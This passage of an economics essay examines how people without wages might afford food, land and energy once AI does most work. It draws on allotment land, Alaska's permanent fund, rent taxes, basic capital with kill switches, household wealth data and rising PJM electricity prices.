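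Another reason for the difference is divided ownership. Few allotment owners made wills, and many were not allowed to, so each plot passed in shares to all the heirs. If every owner has three children, one plot has 243 owners after five successions. The Supreme Court described a tract with 439 owners that earned $1,080 a year, an average of less than $2.50 each. On a tract with 20 or more owners, a lease needs the consent of the owners of half the shares, and finding them can cost more than the rent. The number of separate shares in allotted land rose from 350,000 in 1984 to 3.15 million in 2001.

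Congress tried to reverse this by ordering that the smallest shares pass to the tribe when their owners died, but the Supreme Court struck this down in 1987 and again in 1997 as a taking of property without compensation. From 2012 to 2022, the government paid willing sellers $1.69 billion for shares equivalent to 2.9 million acres and transferred them to tribes. Cleary reports that without further purchases, the number of shares will return to its old level by 2038.

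The difficulty of borrowing is partly an advantage for survival, because a bank can't foreclose on land it can't accept as security. Division among heirs is a worse problem, because a ban on sales doesn't help the farm feed more people.

A ban that applied only to sales to AIs would reduce both problems, since one heir could buy out the others and a bank could sell a repossessed farm to another person. Dippel and colleagues point to Mexico, where farmers on communal land received full title between 1993 and 2006 and each community then chose whether members could sell to outsiders. The ban would keep land in human ownership, but the people who need it would not necessarily own it, since a few rich people could buy it all and lease it to AIs. Regulators would also have to stop AIs from buying through human agents.

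### Alaska's permanent fund

Dippel and colleagues found that tribally owned land was used more intensively than individual trust land, but less intensively than land with full title. Pooled ownership avoids division among heirs because nobody inherits a particular piece. Alaska has pooled money from oil in a similar way.

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The fund holds shares, bonds, property and other assets from around the world, worth more than $80 billion in 2025. Since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. Residents can't sell their future dividends, and they lose them if they move away. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, contrast Alaska's fund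 with Norway's, which pays for public services.

The first dividend was $1,000. Later ones ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000 again. US consumer prices had more than tripled since the first dividend, so it bought less than a third as much. Two dividends of $1,000 would cover a sixth of the couple's $12,000 basket. If the fund instead paid out 5% of its value each year, divided equally among Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, a couple would receive about $11,000, nearly enough to buy the basket.

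They receive less because the state also uses the money to pay for government. For more than 30 years the dividend followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed and left a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the dividend annually, like other spending, and that the governor could veto it. Since 2018 the state has funded both dividends and public services from the same yearly withdrawal, so a larger dividend leaves less for services. Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been about $3,800.

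So the principal, which the constitution protects, survived, while politicians reduced the dividend through the ordinary political process. No Alaskan lost property, because residents own neither shares in the fund nor a right to a particular sum. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and cutting the dividend let politicians avoid introducing one or closing schools, so this is not a case of voters losing power to a government that no longer needed them. Most Alaskans could also work. If people needed the dividend to eat, they would probably defend it much harder, but a cut would also do far more damage.

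The Alaska Permanent Fund does little to protect Alaskans against expensive energy. It invests oil revenue in a mixed portfolio whose income may not keep up with fuel prices. In 2022, when oil was expensive and the state had money to spare, legislators added $662 to each payment as energy relief, but residents had no right to it.

### Taxing the rent from scarce resources

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government can tax the owners of a fixed resource without reducing its supply. A tax on land leaves the same amount of land, whereas a tax on machines may discourage people from building them. They argue that taxing unexpected gains on existing machines wouldn't reduce supply either, though in practice a government would struggle to tax these gains without also discouraging new machines. If such taxes are feasible, AI that replaces workers could leave nobody worse off.

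Suppose output is 100 in the version of Barnett's model where land has a weight of 0.2, with people earning 50 in wages and landowners receiving 20 in rent. After a 1,000-fold increase in machines and other capital, people's wages fall to about 12.6 and rents rise to about 5,000. A tax of less than 1% on the increase in rents would replace the lost wages.

This would restore people's ability to buy output in general but not land, which has become about 250 times as expensive. To afford land, they need a percentage of the rent rather than a fixed sum. The revenue from a 4% tax on all land rent would always be enough to rent 4% of the land by value, however high rents rise. By the earlier calculation, growing enough wheat to feed everyone takes about 4% of the land. The rate would therefore be sufficient if farmland were worth no more per hectare than other land, though a crowded country that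 taxed only its own land would need a higher one. People would also need money for seed, energy and medical care.

A rent tax mainly helps tenants and people with no property, but it could drive out owners such as the couple in the city flat. Sharing the revenue equally among everyone would soften this, because someone whose land is worth the average per person would get back exactly what they pay. The state could also exempt enough land to house and feed each person.

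All of this requires political power every year, because someone has to set the rate, value the land and collect from owners who may include very rich AIs. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes taxing large fortunes whether humans or AIs hold them. It presents a big AI share as little cause for concern, because it predicts that property rights for AIs would make the economy grow faster. But economic growth would not replace the farmland if AIs took half of it.

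### Who should control the capital

Trammell and Ho compare ways of distributing money to people, leaving aside how governments would raise it. They rank proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. Under a universal basic income, people control that capital only as voters. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. The proposal that gives people the most control would also give owners kill switches that could shut down or destroy their machines.

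| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Continuing need for political power |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | People have neither wages nor property | High: governments can cut payments every year |
| Basic services, such as free food and housing | Necessities cost more than people can pay | High: governments must keep supplying them |
| Public fund | People own too little or invest badly | Medium: governments can redirect the payout |
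| Basic capital | People start with too little property | Lower: courts must protect the shares, and taxes must stay moderate |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Governments or companies stop respecting people's claims | Lowest, while others need the machines |

Control of capital matters because workers now have leverage through their ability to strike, which they would lose if robots did all the work. The ability to shut off capital might replace it. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could also organize. However, they also note that rich countries keep supporting elderly and disabled people whose labor they don't consider valuable.

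A kill switch would lose much of its force as the human share of capital shrank. If humans owned half a percent of all capital, as they did after 30 years in the earlier example, shutting down everything they owned might barely inconvenience anyone else. The size of the human share would then matter for survival because it affects bargaining power, even if it had no effect on prices.

Basic capital has a precedent in allotment, which gave each household an equal piece of productive property. Recipients who could freely sell their shares might lose them as quickly as households lost their allotted land. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling, and on borrowing against a basic income. Such limits would do less harm with shares than with land. A company can run its factories without needing permission from each of 439 heirs to a share, and a fund can split a share into tiny pieces without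 making it less productive.

But a one-time grant would not provide for people born later. A public fund could pay every new child if it grew with the population and did not also have to pay every copied mind.

Korinek and Stiglitz mention giving workers shares in companies so that workers gain whenever shareholders do. The shares would offset dilution and lost wages but, like other ordinary shares, would protect people from rising food prices only if dividends kept up.

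### Choosing an index

An income that doesn't keep up with the price of necessities only postpones the problem. Korinek warns that computers and robots may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. A general price index could then mislead as badly as the one in the example of the couple's pension. The payment should follow the local price of a fixed list of necessities, weighted by what a poor household needs rather than what the average household buys.

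Korinek and Stiglitz would instead link the income to resource prices. This can be far too generous if technology reduces how much of a resource people need. At a rent of $100,000 a hectare, the 725 square meters that grow one person's wheat cost $7,250 a year. If food factories could feed the same person from 30 square meters, the land would cost $300 a year. An income linked to rent would still cover the wheat field, while one linked to the price of the cheapest adequate diet would reflect the saving. The cheaper diet should count only once people can buy it.

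Frequent adjustments to an income matter when prices rise quickly. If the price of rice at Bolpur had risen at a steady rate from December 1941 to May 1943, an income adjusted once a year would have bought only 30% as much rice by the end of the first year as at the start. An income adjusted every month would never have bought less than 90% of the starting amount.

Whoever pays the income should not be able to change the price index it is tied to. In 2011 the British government switched public pensions to an index that usually grows more slowly than the previous one. An income that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the price of necessities buys about a quarter less of them after 30 years. A constitution could fix the list of necessities and let courts enforce it, though people would still need enough political power to keep that constitution.

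The payer also needs revenue that rises with the index. A fund that promised everyone enough money to buy food but held only shares in computing companies could go bankrupt when food became expensive. Revenue from a rent tax would rise with the price of land. Alternatively, the fund could own farmland, power stations and housing directly. To feed a million people on a wheat diet, it would need about 725 square kilometers of average wheat land.

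## Current data: who owns assets, and what AI demand does to prices

Most people don't own enough to live on. If they did, there would be little need for a public fund or a grant of shares. Even in rich countries, the typical household is much poorer than the couple with an unmortgaged home and $400,000 in savings.

### What the poorer half of the world owns

The poorest half of the world's adults, about 2.8 billion people, own 2% of all personal wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*. The richest tenth own three-quarters. Adults in the poorer half own an average of €6,500 each, which Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) converts to $7,550. At a 4% return, that would pay about $300 a year, or 83 cents a day.

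Even bare subsistence costs more than that. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, as about 10% of people do. A person would need about $27,400 to receive $3 a day at a 4% return, and the average adult in the poorer half has little more than a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because prices differ between countries. Many people also have far less than the average. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), which covers 56 countries and territories, estimates that just over 41% of adults own less than $10,000. Together they have $3.2 trillion, an average of about $2,000 each.

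Adults in the poorer half live mainly by working, so they would be in immediate danger if wages collapsed. Their wealth has grown by about 3.4% a year since the mid-1990s, slightly faster than that of the richest tenth. At that rate, the average adult among them would take about 39 years to reach $27,400.

Humanity as a whole already receives enough property income to live on. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* puts capital's share of world income at 47%, up from 39% in 1980. Average income is nearly €14,000 a year per person, so property income divided equally would give everyone about €6,600, several times the extreme poverty line. The poorer half of humanity would go hungry without wages because they own so little property.

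Figures in dollars understate the protection that many poor people get from growing their own food. The world has roughly 600 million farms, and about five in six are smaller than two hectares. At average wheat yields, even half a hectare could feed about seven people. A family living off such a plot might survive a rise in food prices that would ruin an American tenant with ten times its wealth. However, many small farmers get lower yields, buy part of their food or lack secure title to their land. Farms of under two hectares cover only about an eighth of the world's farmland. In the United States, only about one household in 70 runs a farm.

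### What a typical household in a rich country owns

UBS estimates that the average American adult has $696,277 in wealth, more than in any other country except Switzerland. But half of American adults have less than $68,998, a median that ranks 28th. At a 4% return, two Americans with median wealth would receive $5,500 a year from their combined $138,000. Two Germans with median wealth would receive $4,300, so neither pair could buy the $12,000 basket. Two Belgians would receive $22,000 and could afford it, if all their wealth paid a return.

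US government figures are somewhat higher. The Federal Reserve surveys family finances every three years, and *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) presents the latest results. Median family wealth was $192,900 in 2022 (24/7 Wall St., *American Families’ Net Worth Jumped 37% Since 2019*, 2026). By 2025 it had risen 2% after inflation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%*, 2026), to about $215,000 in 2025 prices. The two estimates differ partly because the Federal Reserve counts families and UBS counts adults. Disslbacher, Morelli and Targa (2026) find that such choices affect estimates substantially, and that data on individuals usually show more inequality than data on households.

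The table uses the Federal Reserve's survey. The figures by race come from *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026), and the figure for the richest tenth comes from *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (ABC News, 2026).

| US households, 2025 | Median wealth | Yearly income at 4% | Return needed to pay $12,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
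| Black | $36,800 | $1,472 | 33% |
| Hispanic | $79,600 | $3,184 | 15% |
| All | about $215,000 | $8,600 | 5.6% |
| White | $332,100 | $13,284 | 3.6% |
| Asian | $677,600 | $27,104 | 1.8% |
| Richest tenth | $3.6 million | $144,000 | 0.3% |

The table overstates what the typical household could spend, because it treats a home as if it paid cash. UBS notes that a home is the largest asset for most people with up to a few million dollars, and that it provides money to spend only when they sell it. A family that sells then has to pay rent, which the $12,000 basket doesn't include. If AI raised returns to 6%, the typical household's $215,000 would cover the basket only if all of it paid cash. If half is in the home, the other half has to return about 11%.

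Many homeowners also owe money on their homes. According to the ABA Banking Journal, 66.1% of American families owned their home in 2022, and about 42% of all families had debt secured on it, so about a quarter owned a home outright. The median debt among those who owed was $155,600. Even at 4%, the interest on that is more than $6,000 a year, and a family that lost its wages and fell behind could lose the home.

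Shares would be the most direct way to gain from an AI boom, but 44% of American families own none, even through funds or retirement accounts. According to David Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026), the 19% of families who own shares directly have a median holding of $30,000. The mean is $524,300 because a few portfolios are very large. At 4%, the median holding pays $1,200 a year, a tenth of the basket's cost.

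Poorer Americans have almost nothing to earn a return on. The poorer half of U.S. households holds 2.3% of household wealth, according to David Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). In an October 2025 survey, 63% of American adults could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, according to Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). By Trammell's figure, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so no rate of return would support them.

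Wealth has also been shifting toward older people, who will need it for the fewest years. Between 2022 and 2025, median wealth rose 37% among families headed by someone aged 75 or older and fell 23% among the youngest families. Some young people will inherit wealth, but those whose parents rent and have no savings won't.

Governments would struggle to make up the difference from what they already own. Private wealth has grown to more than five times the world's yearly income, while public wealth has stayed at 80 to 90% of that income. In North America and Oceania, governments owe more than they own, so any public fund there would need new taxes or gifts of shares.

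### How rich would donors have to be?

Private donors might support people who own too little. Rudolf Laine, who writes on AI, estimated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold, or double about 16 times, before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth.

His figures can be reconstructed as follows:

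- $500,000 for each of 8 billion people comes to $4,000 trillion.
- If that is 1% of the billionaires' wealth, they must have $400,000 trillion.
- Dividing by 70,000 gives a starting figure of about $5.7 trillion.

Laine had in mind an economy that doubles every few months, where 16 doublings would not take long. At one doubling every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, they would take 24 years. The World Inequality Lab finds that billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s. At that rate, 16 doublings would take 144 years.

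People could survive on much less than $500,000. A gift of $27,400 each, which pays $3 a day at 4%, would require 12 doublings. If billionaires gave 1% of their wealth every year and people spent the money instead of investing it, just over seven doublings would be enough. Those would take about 11 years at Hanson's pace and 65 years at 8% growth. But everyone would then depend on the donors continuing to give.

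The calculation depends on an assumption about prices, because Laine measured wealth by the necessities it can buy, not in dollars. Suppose fortunes double every year but the price of necessities rises by 50% a year. The fortunes then buy only a third more each year, and the 16 doublings take 39 years instead of 16. If the price of necessities also doubles every year, the doublings never happen. So whether donors could feed everyone depends on whether land and energy become scarce, as they do in the models with fixed resources.

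Laine was not confident that donors or governments would step in. Like Kulveit, he expected governments to have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed. He also thought even material comfort could be at risk if economic growth under AI was slower than he had assumed.

### Electricity prices in the eastern United States

The best evidence that AI already raises the price of a necessity is for electricity. PJM runs the electric grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions to make sure enough power will be available when demand is highest. Power plants offer to be on standby in a future year, and utilities pay the winning price and pass the cost on to their customers. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the recent prices.

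| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

The price has risen more than 11-fold. PJM, state governors and federal regulators agreed on a cap, and the price reached it in each of the last three auctions. Without the cap, the price would have risen further. Utility Dive reports that one of these auctions would have cost 20%, or $3.2 billion, more.

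Monitoring Analytics, an independent market monitor, estimates that data centers accounted for 38% of the $16.4 billion total cost of the latest auction, held in mid-2026, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, their share was 46%, or $29.4 billion. This fits PJM's own forecast (2025) of peak demand for 2027/28, which is about 5,250 megawatts higher than its forecast for the year before. Data centers account for nearly 5,100 of those megawatts.

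These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without data centers. More old power plants might have closed, for example, in which case prices would have fallen less. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that hadn't been built yet. Some may never open, so customers can end up paying for demand that never appears. PJM's staff have suggested that utilities check for duplicate proposals and that developers put down financial security for the power they expect to need.

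So far, the cost is small compared with the price of staying alive. The $6.3 billion attributed to data centers in the latest auction is $94 per person PJM serves. For two people, that is $188 a year, or 1.6% of the $12,000 basket. This probably overstates the effect on household bills, because data centers and other businesses pay part of the $6.3 billion.

After the auction for 2026/27, PJM estimated that some customers' bills would rise by 1.5 to 5%, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. On a bill of $150 a month, this would be $27 to $90 a year. The estimate covers only the rise in the capacity price from $269.92 to $329.17. The previous year's rise was four times as large, so its effect on bills was probably larger too.

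### When more demand lowers the price

Data centers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because they spread a grid's large fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and plants and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it has to charge $100 for each. If a data center buys another 2 million and the utility has spare capacity, the cost per megawatt-hour falls to $83. But if the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year to serve the data center, the cost rises to $108.

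Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found signs of the first effect. Average retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in states where electricity use grew most. This is a correlation, and cheap electricity may have attracted data centers to those states. Also, if large companies get better rates, the average price across all customers can fall while households pay more.

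The finding is compatible with the price rises in PJM. Most of the period came before the expensive auctions took effect in June 2025, at a time when many grids still had spare power plants. PJM no longer has spare plants, and it has fallen more than a percentage point short of its reserve capacity target in two auctions in a row.

### Is electricity a fixed resource?

Companies have hardly begun to build more power plants in PJM, though high prices should lead them to. Power Magazine reports that new and upgraded plants supplied only 525 megawatts in the latest auction, down from 2,668 two auctions earlier. Total supply on offer rose by 3,447 megawatts, so most of the increase came from other sources. PJM blames the shortfall on surging demand from data centers and on global supply chain problems. According to New Jersey's investigation, investors are also wary because they don't know how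 many data centers will open or how PJM will change its rules.

Electricity supply can still grow despite these obstacles, because manufacturers can make more turbines and transformers, and there is much more sunlight than people use. A price cap protects customers but also weakens the incentive to build, so the shortage could last for years. A temporary shortage is still far less dangerous than a permanent one to people who live on savings. If the couple spend $1,200 a year on electricity and the price doubles for five years, they need an extra $6,000. If the price stays doubled forever, they need an extra $30,000 in savings, earning 4% a year, to cover the increase.

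Some customers may gain more from owning shares in the companies bidding for power than they lose to higher bills. If a family has $30,000 in shares and an AI boom raises their value by 10%, it gains $3,000, enough to cover $188 a year in higher bills for almost 16 years. Families without shares pay the higher bills with no such gain. In the scenarios where AIs own themselves and their earnings, much of the gain would go to the AIs, and human shareholders would lose part of this compensation. PJM's auctions are therefore better evidence of how AI demand affects prices than of how it would affect humanity's total wealth.

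### Land, water and memory chips

Land prices have risen sharply in a few places. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre for some sites. An average acre of American cropland costs around $6,000. The county's supply of land is fixed, so homeowners who want to leave can sell at a large gain, while tenants and new buyers face more competition for space. But companies are paying mainly for nearby power lines and fast data connections, which they can build elsewhere. These prices are not evidence that AI has made farmland in general more expensive.

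Data centers in the United States use little of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023, and American public water systems take in more than twice that every day. The effect can still be serious where many data centers draw on one small river or aquifer, because the local supply may be expensive or impossible to expand. Operators can switch to cooling systems that use less water, but these often need more electricity.

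Memory chips are a clearer case of AI companies outbidding consumers. As manufacturers shifted more production to memory for AI servers, the price of ordinary computer memory more than doubled in late 2025. That December, the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could better supply its large, fast-growing customers. People can survive without new computers, and manufacturers can build more factories, though this takes several years. Expensive chips may delay the danger to people without wages, because they slow the growth in AI's demand for land and energy.

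All of this demand is tiny compared with the demand in the models with fixed resources. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Solar farms producing 100 kilowatts per hectare could supply that from about 4,700 square kilometers, which is less than a thousandth of the 6 million square kilometers needed to feed everyone on wheat.

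Data centers' electricity use would have to double just over ten times before the solar farms took up as much land as the wheat. The agency expected use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which means doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, ten doublings would take about half a century, so a household with savings would have decades to buy land. If use doubled every 18 months instead, the household would have about 15 years.
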